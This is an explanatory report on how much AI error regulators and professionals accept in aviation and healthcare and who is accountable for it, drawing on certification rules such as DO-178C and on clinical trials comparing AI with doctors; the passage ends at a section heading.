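# Acceptable error and accountability for AI in aviation and healthcare

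## What safety-critical work is and what AI does in it

Safety-critical work is work whose failure can kill or seriously injure people. Examples include flying an airliner, keeping aircraft apart in the air, reading a scan for cancer and prescribing a drug. Airlines, air traffic services and hospitals now use artificial intelligence (AI) in or close to such work. Regulators, professional bodies and courts have to decide how much AI error to accept and who should be accountable for the harm it causes.

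Engineers and regulators discuss error in terms of risk, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity, meaning how much harm an error does if nothing stops it. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. A fault that occurs once in a million flights and kills 200 people causes an average of 0.0002 deaths per flight, and so does a fault that occurs once in 5,000 flights and kills one person. Aviation regulators treat these two faults differently because they sort failures into classes by severity and permit a lower probability in each worse class. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, also sorts whole products by risk. A tongue depressor belongs to the lowest of three classes and life-sustaining equipment to the highest, where review is strictest (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025, *FDA Oversight*). Many AI devices are in the middle class.

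A safeguard usually makes harm less likely but no less severe. If a radiologist rereads every scan that a program has read, fewer tumours are missed, but a missed tumour is just as dangerous.

### Conventional software, learned models and generative AI

Programmers write conventional software as explicit instructions. A requirement for a small aircraft might be to sound a horn if the landing gear is up while the throttle is near idle. A reviewer can find and check the lines of code that carry out this requirement, and can also check that every line serves a requirement. Autopilots and infusion pumps have run on such software for decades. Reviewers can show that the code meets the requirements this way, but the requirements may themselves be wrong.

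A learned model is software whose behaviour comes from training data and is fixed before use. To build one that finds tumours, developers collect scans that doctors have labelled, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its answers mostly match the labels. None of these numbers represents a written requirement such as "find tumours larger than five millimetres", so a reviewer cannot check that requirement against a specific line of code. Developers can instead run the model on scans from outside the training set and count its mistakes.

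In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) explained that developers of conventional systems break a general requirement into more detailed ones until each matches a piece of the design. The behaviour of a learned model may be hard to describe fully in this way, and its performance depends heavily on the data. EASA therefore wants evidence of how developers selected and labelled their data, as well as tests of the finished model within its operational domain, the stated conditions for which they built and tested it. An error rate measured on one hospital's scanners may not hold for another's, or for a retrained version of the same product. The FDA lets a maker file a plan for expected changes with its first application, and Sandalow and colleagues note that changes within an approved plan need no new review.

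Generative AI consists of learned models that produce open-ended text, images or speech. It includes large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Open-ended output makes these models harder to test. A tumour detector gives one of a few possible answers, and a tester can mark each as right or wrong. A language model that summarises a patient's history could produce any number of acceptable or faulty summaries, and may produce a different one the next time. Some of its errors, which developers call hallucinations, look as plausible as its correct output. The trade publication MedTech Dive identifies the variability of the output as the main obstacle to judging whether medical devices that use generative AI are safe and effective. The FDA (2026) invited public comment on this question in August.

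### From information to autonomous action

The consequences of an AI error depend a good deal on what the system is allowed to do with its output. EASA uses a four-level scale, from Level 0 (analysis with no link to a decision) to Level 3 (operations with little or no human intervention in real time). A similar scale fits medicine, although the boundaries between levels are rough.

In its most limited role, an AI system supplies information without recommending what to do. An airline's safety department can use a machine-learning model to search flight records for patterns that point to a new hazard, and a hospital can use one to measure a tumour on a scan.

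An advisory system recommends an action and leaves the decision to a person. In September 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began limited use of SMART, a planning tool that suggests schedule and route changes that staff must review (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*). The FDA cleared a medical advisory system the same month. The software marks where it detects suspected abnormalities on a chest X-ray (Imaging Technology News, 2026, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*), and the radiologist decides what each mark means.

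In supervised action, the system acts while a person watches and can step in. The familiar example in aviation is an autopilot that holds altitude while two pilots monitor it. In radiology, triage software can move a suspicious scan to the front of the queue without anyone's approval, but a radiologist still reads every scan. *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026) describes an FDA-cleared product that looks for 14 conditions in a single CT scan.

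An autonomous system acts without a person approving each action, and at the highest level of autonomy no one has to monitor it either. The breast-screening software Vara reached that level in Europe in September 2026. Blake reports that its new certificate covers 32 countries and allows it to file reports on normal examinations without direct review by a radiologist. The closest equivalent in aviation is probably Garmin's Autoland, which can land certain small aircraft if the pilot becomes incapacitated.

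The aviation examples on the two upper steps, the autopilot and Autoland, are conventional software, while the medical ones are learned models. Aviation has automated far more of its work than medicine has, but it has been slower to let learned models take actions. EASA still treats advanced automation by AI as a longer-term prospect, and it did not publish draft guidance extending to Level 3 until June 2026.

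### What airlines and hospitals use now

EASA says aviation companies and authorities are already exploring AI to assist aircrew and controllers, support flight operations, operate drones, predict maintenance needs and analyse safety data. It expects near-term uses to be incremental. SMART, a typical example, helps staff plan the flow of traffic, often hours or days ahead.

Most of what an airline might do with AI cannot kill anyone. A ticketing model that sets a bad price loses money, and a customer chatbot that misstates the refund rules annoys a passenger and perhaps leads to a claim. Flight control and separation (keeping aircraft a safe distance apart) are safety-critical because an error in either can destroy an aircraft before anyone corrects it. Advice on traffic flow is less dangerous as long as someone else handles separation. According to the FAA's *SMART One Pager*, controllers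 remain responsible for separation, so a poor forecast should cause a delay, not a collision.

Maintenance prediction can be safety-critical or not, depending on how the airline uses it. A model uses sensor data from engines and other parts to estimate which part is likely to fail soon. If its warnings only add inspections to the normal schedule, a missed failure leaves the airline no worse off than before. But if the airline cancels a scheduled inspection because the model rates a part as healthy, a missed failure could cause a crash. EASA's rule for AI tools follows this distinction. A tool may need no formal qualification if people fully and independently verify its output, but it does need one if they rely on the output in safety-related work without that check.

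Medicine has many more AI products in use than aviation, and most of them read images. The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, according to *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). Radiology accounts for 1,230 of them, cardiology for 154 and neurology for 76. The agency authorised 18 such devices in 2016 and 335 in 2025. Devices on the list find tumours on scans, detect abnormal heart rhythms, and help staff capture usable ultrasound pictures.

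The figure is probably too low, because the FDA compiles the list from AI-related terms in public summaries and warns that it is not comprehensive. The software firm IntuitionLabs also found that the latest decision on the September list dates from 29 June. The figure measures permission to sell, which is weaker than proof of benefit to patients. Mesko counts 1,553 devices that came through the 510(k) route, in which a maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, usually without a new clinical trial. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and journals for every AI device cleared by early December 2025. He could link only 34 of the 1,357 to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward from the start. Three had an evaluation of outcomes that matter directly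 to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. Many of the others may well help patients, but for most of them nobody has published the kind of study that would show it.

No device on the list uses generative AI, but doctors do use it, mainly for note-taking. The software listens to a consultation and drafts the record, which the doctor is supposed to check. Sandalow and colleagues explain that a tool probably falls outside FDA oversight if it only transcribes clinical notes, but could count as a medical device if it also suggests a diagnosis or treatment. Yet even a tool that only transcribes can put patients at risk, because the next clinician may trust a note that gives the wrong dose or omits an allergy.

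Generative tools are also moving closer to treatment. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA has given breakthrough status, which speeds up review, to several tools, including two that interpret chest X-rays and draft the radiologist's report. A separate FDA pilot exempts some makers from prior authorisation while they collect data from real patients. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone through an AI voice agent. A state pilot in Utah lets an AI system renew certain prescriptions. Patients also ask medical questions of general chatbots that the FDA does not regulate. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive she considers this one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI for health.

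### Why aviation and medicine differ

Aviation is more standardised than medicine. Pilots of one aircraft type train on the same procedures and use the same checklists, and the aircraft share an approved design, so a test result from one aircraft applies reasonably well to the rest. Patients vary much more than aircraft do. Hospitals buy different scanners, keep their records in different ways and serve different populations, and two competent doctors may treat the same illness differently.

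Aviation and healthcare also differ in how people learn about mistakes. Airliner accidents are rare and public. Investigators recover the flight recorders and publish their findings, and regulators can then order a change to every aircraft of the type. Medical errors are frequent, and they harm one person at a time in thousands of separate places. Many go unnoticed, and most consulting rooms have no equivalent of a flight recorder. Because the patient was already ill, a death after a missed diagnosis can look like a death from the disease, and the doctor who missed it may never hear what happened.

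Regulators can't compare the safety of an AI system with that of human pilots by counting airliner crashes. Crashes are so rare that a meaningful count would take far too long, and people would die in the meantime. Aviation authorities therefore have to judge whether a system is safe enough mainly through analysis and testing before it is used. In medicine, researchers can count errors within an ordinary trial if someone later establishes the right answer, for example by a biopsy. Outside trials, a hospital may overlook an AI system's mistakes as easily as it overlooks a doctor's.

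Aviation and healthcare also start from different levels of safety. Commercial flying is already so safe that a new system could improve it only slightly but could make it much worse, which helps to explain EASA's position that AI "cannot lower safety expectations". Medicine has more to gain, since a diagnostic tool with known flaws might still do less harm than current practice, particularly where the patient would otherwise face a long wait or see no specialist at all.

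### Four positions on using AI in such work

Some argue that airlines and hospitals should use AI wherever it does less harm than people do in the same task. Others would require the maker to prove a fixed level of safety before anyone uses the system, however well people perform. A third group, with strong support among pilots, controllers and doctors, accepts AI as an aid but wants a trained professional to stay in charge and answer for the outcome. The most recent proposal, mainly from medicine, is to license AI systems much as states license clinicians, with examinations, a period of supervised practice and a licence that authorities can withdraw.

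## The case for using AI wherever it harms fewer people than professionals do

Doctors miss cancers, and pilots crash aircraft that have nothing wrong with them. Supporters of this position argue that if an AI system does less harm than professionals at the same task, a hospital or airline that refuses to use it is choosing the option that injures more people. In their view, regulators should compare the system with current practice rather than with perfection, and should count the deaths that a delay would allow as well as those the system would cause.

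*The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), a report from the US research institute RAND, estimated how many lives would be lost by delaying self-driving cars. It compared allowing the cars on the road once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In nearly all the futures it modelled, allowing them earlier saved more lives, sometimes hundreds of thousands over several decades. This was partly because the report assumed that the cars would improve faster if more people used them. That may not hold for a medical model that stays the same until its maker retrains it.

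In medicine, the argument is as much about access as skill. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori) bases Microsoft's case for diagnostic AI on growing demand, unsustainable costs and the billions of people whose needs go unmet. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here* describes AI as a possible "bridge" between what Kenyan patients need and what local clinics can provide, but also raises the question of whether enthusiasts are honest about how much remains to be done.

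### How often doctors and pilots err

*Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (David Newman-Toker and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known estimate of harm from misdiagnosis in the United States, about 371,000 deaths and 424,000 permanent disabilities a year. For each of 15 dangerous diseases, the researchers multiplied the number of new cases by the share that doctors miss or diagnose late, and then by the share of those patients who suffer serious harm. The miss rates came from earlier studies and ranged from 1.5% for heart attacks to 62% for spinal abscesses. The 15 diseases account for only about half of the total, and the rest is an extrapolation to all other diseases.

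Studies that review patients' records usually give lower figures. Andrew Auerbach and colleagues (2024) had doctors review the records of 2,428 US hospital patients who had died or been moved to intensive care. The reviewers found a diagnostic error in 23% of cases, but judged that an error had contributed to only 6.6% of the deaths. Even this may overstate the loss of life, because many of these patients were very ill. In Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer's (2001) study of deaths in US veterans' hospitals, reviewers rated 23% as at least possibly preventable. After accounting for how long the patients would otherwise have lived and for disagreement between reviewers, Hayward and Hofer estimated that the best possible care would have given only 0.5% of the patients at least three more months in good mental condition.

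These totals suggest a lot of room for improvement, but how much of the harm a particular AI system would prevent depends on the error rate of the people who now do the same task for the same patients. That rate can be high. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* gives detection rates of about 70% to 72% for the German screening programme, even though two radiologists read each mammogram (a breast X-ray).

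Errors are harder to measure in primary care. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) reports a study in which doctors rated consultation notes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. The ratings imply that clinicians without AI made a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits and a treatment error in about 57%. However, pairs of raters often disagreed about whether a note contained an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The 57% figure therefore partly reflects how strict the raters were.

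Human error is usually said to play a part in 70% to 80% of aviation accidents, a figure Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann gave in 2000 when they presented their scheme for classifying such errors. Supporters of automation sometimes misread this as the share of accidents that would disappear if software replaced the crew. The figure includes errors by mechanics, controllers and managers as well as pilots, and it covers accidents in which human error was only one of several causes. Pilots are also the last people who can correct a fault that began elsewhere. If a sensor fails, the autopilot reacts wrongly and the crew does not recover in time, investigators will probably list the crew's response among the causes.

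The figure also leaves out every flight on which the crew prevented an accident. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook et al., NASA, 2019) cites an estimate that pilots deal with an aircraft malfunction on about one normal flight in five. Airliners have one or two accidents per million flights, so crews handle well over 100,000 malfunctions for each accident to which human error contributes. Most of these malfunctions are minor, but a fair comparison would have to include the serious ones. Nobody knows how many of those a learned model would handle correctly, so direct comparisons between AI and professionals come almost entirely from medicine.

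### Trials that compare AI with doctors

In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* announced the most striking of these comparisons, published in *Science*. The system, MAI-DxO, has a language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diagnoses, and another picks the tests that best distinguish between them. The other three look for contrary evidence, object to wasteful tests and check the panel's work.

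*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the study, turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interviews. The doctor or AI system starts with a summary of two or three sentences and must ask questions and order tests. A separate language model holds the case file and reveals only what the participant asks for. If the participant orders a test that the real patient never had, this model makes up a plausible result, because replying "not available" would hint that the participant was on the wrong track. Physicians reviewed 508 of this model's replies and found that none gave away the diagnosis. Another model marks the final diagnosis as correct if it would lead to much the same treatment as the true one.

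MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of these cases correctly. General physicians correctly diagnosed 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet search, as Park (박, 2026) reported in *의사보다 낫네* ("Better than a doctor"), an article for the Korean news site iNews24. On more typical cases, from US emergency admissions, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The study compared AI with doctors working without it, so it is directly relevant to whether AI could do the task alone.

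The lead on the hard cases is large, but its size depends on who the doctors were and what they could use. The doctors scored 14 points higher when they had access to books and a search engine. They were also generalists, an important qualification that Revell includes in the title of *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (2026). According to Park, the technology site TechCrunch objected that specialists or a team would usually take on such cases in a real hospital.

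The simulation also removes much of what makes practice difficult. Simulated patients do not forget their symptoms or deteriorate while they wait for a scan. Every journal case has a definite diagnosis, so those cases cannot show how often the system would diagnose a disease in someone who has none. Microsoft has since begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

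Another study in *Science*, from April 2026, used real records from Beth Israel's emergency department. OpenAI's o1 model gave the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, in 67% of early cases, against roughly 50% to 55% for two experienced doctors, according to Rock-Torcivia's *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians* (2026). The model had only the information that the hospital had recorded by that point. "It works for making diagnoses in the real world," Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, said in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026).

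Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, thought the press release went too far. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, he noted that the model's task was to give a second opinion on a diagnosis, not to manage a patient in real time. The model also depended on staff who had examined the patient and recorded their findings.

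Besides reaching a correct final diagnosis, a doctor needs a good list of alternatives early in an emergency, so as not to send home a patient with chest pain before ruling out a heart attack. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) summarises a study in which language models did well on final diagnoses but worse on such lists. Supporters reply that published tests usually lag behind the technology. According to an article described by the medical reference service epocrates, most of the models in these studies are already outdated, and researchers often tested them without any setup for clinical work. That is a fair reason to expect better scores from newer models, but it does not address Carneiro's point about the task.

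### Trials that add AI to a professional's work

The best evidence that AI can help in routine care comes from breast screening. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each examination for risk and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the examinations with high scores and one read the rest, so AI took the place of the second radiologist for most women in this group.

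*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, with 44% less reading work. The reduced workload matters because screening programmes are short of radiologists, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

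A higher detection rate does not prove that women benefit, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused illness. The trial's main measure was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and that are diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could easily be due to chance, since the true rate with AI might be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher than without it. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher, so the AI group narrowly met their standard.

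Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference. Both groups had the same rate of false alarms. The trial is good evidence for AI-supported screening, at least in a programme like Sweden's. It is much less direct evidence for letting AI read normal mammograms on its own, because a radiologist looked at every examination.

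Penda Health ran the largest tests of a language model in ordinary consultations. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during the visit. It shows a green, yellow or red signal, and the clinician must acknowledge a red warning before continuing. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship but are not doctors. In a Michigan Public (2026) report, one of them, Njeri, credited the tool with catching a condition in a child she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery.

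In a study of 39,849 visits by Korom and colleagues, clinicians who had the AI tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Korom and colleagues estimated that Penda could prevent diagnostic errors in about 22,000 visits a year by giving the tool to all its clinicians. The improvement was small in the first month and grew after managers began coaching staff to act on the tool's warnings. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI paid for the study, and several of its employees helped write it.

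In a later randomised trial at Penda, Agweyu and colleagues followed 9,691 patients for 14 days and had experts decide whether each one's treatment had failed. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that AI lowered the odds of failure by 23%, but the result was compatible with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. The notes and written treatment plans were clearly better with AI, and reviewers attributed no serious harm to the tool. Cases like Njeri's may well be real but too rare to show up in a trial where about 98% of patients do well with or without AI.

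Better notes may also give a false impression of better care. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, a study of two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Health workers examined each patient, wrote a care plan and revised it after reading advice from a language model. A physician examined the same patient separately and later judged both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the advice was helpful. Academic doctors who saw only the paperwork preferred the revised plans. But the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, and laboratory tests showed no gain in detecting malaria, anaemia or urinary infections.

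A reviewer who sees only the notes cannot tell what the health worker failed to ask or notice. This weakens the first Penda study, which relied on such reviews, more than it weakens the later trial or MASAI. Health workers in Kano were also only slightly more likely than chance to accept the advice that brought their plans closer to the physician's, so a system that outscores doctors on a test may achieve much less as an adviser.

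### Which baseline to use

"Safer than people" can mean safer than the average professional, the best one, a professional who uses AI, or nobody at all. An example based on the MASAI trial shows how much this matters. Among 1,000 screened women with breast cancer, two radiologists would find 738 of the cancers at the sensitivities measured in the trial, and radiologists with AI support would find 805. Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI system working alone would find 770 and the country's best pair of radiologists would find 820.

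| Alternative to AI alone | Cancers the alternative finds | Result of using AI alone (770 found) |
|---|---|---|
| Two typical radiologists | 738 | 32 more found |
| The best two radiologists | 820 | 50 fewer found |
| Radiologists with AI support | 805 | 35 fewer found |
| No screening | 0 | 770 more found |

The same system looks like an improvement in two rows and a step backwards in the other two. False alarms also matter. At Swedish cancer rates, the programme would have to screen about 150,000 women to include 1,000 with the disease. At the trial's false-alarm rate, it would call back some 2,200 healthy women for more tests. Women already face a similar risk where two radiologists do the screening, but where there is no screening, all of these false alarms would be new.

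The right row depends on what would happen if the hospital did not use AI alone. A hospital that already has radiologists with AI support should compare autonomous reading with that combination, and in the example it should keep the radiologists. If a hospital could not find enough radiologists, no screening might be the right comparison, provided someone could treat the cancers the system found. The best two radiologists are rarely a realistic alternative because they cannot read every mammogram in the country.

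Comparing AI with an average, such as the "median clinician" that the FDA has raised as a possible yardstick, can also hide harm to some patients. About half of all clinicians are better than the median, so their patients could be worse off with a machine that outperforms the median. An error count gives a missed sprain the same weight as a missed stroke, so it can favour a system that makes fewer but more serious mistakes.

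The comparison with having no doctor, which supporters of early use often make, applies to fewer cases than it seems to. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that, in low- and middle-income countries, 60% of deaths from treatable conditions occur among people who had already reached the health system. For these patients, the alternative to AI is poor care. Aviation offers a clearer case of having no professional at all. When a plane's only pilot collapses, the passenger's alternative to Garmin's Autoland is usually a crash. An emergency system with a fairly high failure rate would still save lives in that situation, although the same failure rate would be unacceptable on an airliner with two healthy pilots.

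The baseline also changes over time. As more doctors use AI in their daily work, a new system has to do better than those doctors, and comparing it with doctors working from memory becomes a worse measure of what patients would gain.

### Whether people demand more safety from machines

Even if an AI system is safer than the relevant professionals, the public may not accept it. Peng Liu and colleagues (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. Some judged the risk from human drivers and others the risk from self-driving cars. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human drivers to be equally tolerable.

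In *How safe is safe enough?* (2021), Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan used three studies with 4,566 participants to examine why people want self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers. One reason was that most people think they drive better than average, so they see little benefit in a car that is only slightly safer than the average driver. Most of them can't be much better than average, but some are. The average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a careful driver could be safer driving themselves than riding in a car that is only slightly safer than average.

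The other part was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on software even when it performs better than people. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey demonstrated it in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In some of their experiments, participants predicted how well business students would do, with a cash bonus that depended on their predictions. They could use either a statistical model or human judgement. Those who had first watched the model make forecasts, including wrong ones, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it do better than the human. In a follow-up published in 2018, people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

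People do not distrust algorithms in every setting. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people gave more weight to numerical advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Their participants had usually not seen the algorithm fail, which suggests that much of people's distrust comes from seeing algorithms make mistakes.

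Similar attitudes appear in medicine. Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, offered students a free stress assessment. About 40% signed up when a doctor was to do it and 26% when a computer was, even though the researchers described both as equally accurate. In further experiments, people worried that a machine would overlook what was unusual about them.

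Medical staff may apply a double standard too. After an AI tool at a Copenhagen hospital misclassified a patient's knee X-ray, Anders Lenskjold and colleagues (2023) asked radiology staff what error rate they would accept. The average answer was 11.3% for people and 6.8% for AI. Taken literally, these answers imply that staff would reject a tool that was wrong in 9% of cases but keep colleagues who were wrong in 11%, which would lead to 20 more errors for every 1,000 patients.

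Online discussion suggests that people care about more than the error rate. Nayan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems*, analysed 6,514 posts about such concerns from medical communities on Reddit. Human oversight was the most common topic, at 31.6%, just ahead of safety at about 30%. People who post on these forums may not be typical, and the study did not measure how much risk anyone would accept. But patients who want a person to check the AI may not be satisfied by a lower average error rate.

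Whether the extra demand is a bias depends on what people know. Dietvorst's participants had seen both track records and chose the worse forecaster at their own expense, which is hard to defend. A patient facing a new diagnostic system has less evidence. If the system made no serious error in 300 test cases, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1%, and the test cases may not resemble that patient. Doctors have a much longer record. Asking for a safety margin is reasonable when one error rate is much less certain than the other.

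Reacting more strongly to a machine's mistake also makes some sense, because every copy of a model may share the fault that caused it. Engineers call errors that arise from a shared fault common-mode errors. A single failure can therefore indicate a risk to thousands of future patients, whereas one doctor's error reveals little about other doctors.

Neither reason justifies a permanent double standard. If people were responding only to uncertainty, their demands should fall as evidence of safety builds up. Shariff and colleagues found the attitudes behind those demands hard to change, which suggests that some bias remains. A regulator could base a margin on how uncertain the evidence is and reduce it as results from real patients come in. While the margin stays higher than the evidence warrants, patients suffer errors that the system would have prevented.

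## The case for proving a fixed level of safety before use

Before a new aircraft system can be used on passenger flights, its maker has to show that dangerous failures will be rarer than a limit the authorities have set in advance. The limit does not depend on how often pilots make mistakes at the same task. Supporters want AI to meet the limits that apply to everything else on board. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents airline pilots, argues that AI systems "must be regulated and certified to the same standards as any other system".

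A fixed safety standard can rule out a system that is safer than human pilots. Suppose pilots cause one fatal accident in every 10 million flight hours, and a new flight-control system would cause one in every 20 million. Someone comparing the two would install the system, because it would halve the number of fatal accidents. But present rules limit failures that destroy an airliner to one in a billion flight hours. The maker could not certify the system, because it would fail 50 times as often as the rules allow.

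One practical reason for a fixed limit is that accident statistics do not provide a reliable record of human performance to compare a machine against. A fixed limit also stops small losses of safety from adding up when a manufacturer replaces dozens of functions with slightly less safe ones.

### Failure classes and target probabilities

Engineers start by listing the ways each function of the aircraft could fail. They count malfunction and unintended function (the system acts when it should not) as failures, as well as loss of function (Rushby, *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, 2011). They then classify each failure by what it would do to the aircraft and the people in it. US and European guidance for large aircraft, which the FAA last revised in *AC 25.1309-1B* in August 2024, sets a target for each class.

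| Failure class | Typical effect | Official term for the permitted probability | Target per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 1 in 1,000 (for reference; no proof needed) |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work, possibly injuries | Remote | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious injury or death of a few people | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million |
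| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 1 in a billion |

The training firm Sofema (2024) describes an extremely improbable failure as one that nobody expects to see during the working life of all aircraft of a type. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would fly 90 million hours in total. A failure at the limit of one per billion flight hours would have about a 9% chance of happening at least once in that time.

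The one-in-a-billion figure comes from dividing up a larger allowance. The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from an objective of less than one accident from system failures in 10 million flight hours. If a large aircraft could fail in about 100 ways that would each kill people, each failure may use a hundredth of that allowance. The invented flight-control system alone would use half of the aircraft's allowance.

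Under a second rule, engineers must assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however unlikely the failure, and no such failure may be catastrophic. Airliners carry several hydraulic systems and flight computers for this reason. Two copies of the same learned model would offer much less protection, because both would probably make the same error on the same image.

### Software assurance under DO-178C

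A manufacturer can use the records of thousands of similar pumps to estimate how often one will break. Software fails because of design mistakes rather than wear, and those mistakes stay hidden until particular inputs trigger them. Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C*, a guide from a company that sells testing tools, acknowledges that there is no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for such mistakes.

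Aviation authorities therefore look at how people develop the software. The usual standard is DO-178C, which the industry bodies RTCA and EUROCAE issued in 2011. EASA's *AMC 20-115D* allows makers to use another method if they can show that it is equally safe, but few do. The standard has levels that correspond to the failure classes: Level A for software that could contribute to a catastrophic failure, B for hazardous, C for major and D for minor. Rapita Systems counts 71 objectives for Level A, 69 for B, 62 for C and 26 for D. At the higher levels, someone other than the developer must do more of the checks.

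The objectives include written requirements, code reviews and tests. For example, software might sound a horn if the landing gear is up while the throttle is near idle. At Level C, the tests must run every statement in the code. At Level A, they must also show that each condition affects the result by itself. The horn must sound when both conditions are met and stay silent when the tester changes only the gear or only the throttle.

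Meeting all 71 objectives does not produce a failure rate, so it does not show that the program fails less than once in a billion hours. That target applies to failures of the larger system that includes the software. Engineers calculate the hardware's share of the risk and rely on the development process to keep mistakes out of the software.

Aviation has proved that regulators can verify numerical safety limits for hardware, but it has not proved this for software. Papers about AI sometimes blur this distinction. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) describes DO-178 together with the one-in-a-billion target and concludes that aviation has proved that regulators can verify such limits for highly complex systems. Rapita's own summary table encourages the same mistake by listing a failure rate beside each software level.

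The best evidence for DO-178C is its record over several decades of flying. Levy and Perl write that no commercial aircraft is known to have crashed because of a failure in software certified under the standard. Learned models have no comparable record, and the record of DO-178C is evidence for their safety only if their developers can follow the same process.

### Why requirements cannot be traced through a learned model

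An aircraft might use a camera-based system to help it land. Engineers start with the requirement that the aircraft touch down within a marked zone. They then derive a requirement for the system, such as calculating the aircraft's position relative to the runway to within two metres. From that, they derive a requirement for the image software to find the edges of the runway in every picture.

In conventional development, the engineers would then specify how to find an edge. The software might compare the brightness of neighbouring pixels and join the points that lie on a straight line. A programmer would write code for each step, and reviewers could trace every line of code back to the requirement for the landing.

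With a learned model, the chain of requirements stops at "find the edges of the runway". The next level down is the model's weights, the internal numbers it uses to compute its output, and these don't correspond to any written requirement. In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* of July 2024, the FAA describes the links as "broken" at this point.

Other standard software checks also lose their value for neural networks. The code that runs a network is short and mostly repeats multiplication and addition, so processing a single picture runs nearly all of it. A tester could run all of the code without learning whether the model can find a runway in the rain. Reviewers also can't find unintended functions by looking for code that no requirement calls for, because each weight contributes a little to many different outputs. Engineers normally list the ways a part can fail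 and trace the effects of each, but the FAA warns that a learned model's abnormal behaviour may not be "even identifiable" in advance.

The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate. They require a system to do its job and its failures to be acceptably rare or harmless, but they leave open how the maker proves this, and there is no accepted method of proof. The UK CAA's *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* instead treats the current specifications for small aeroplanes as inadequate for machine learning. The practical result is much the same, since a maker needs new criteria under either view.

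### What EASA and the FAA propose instead

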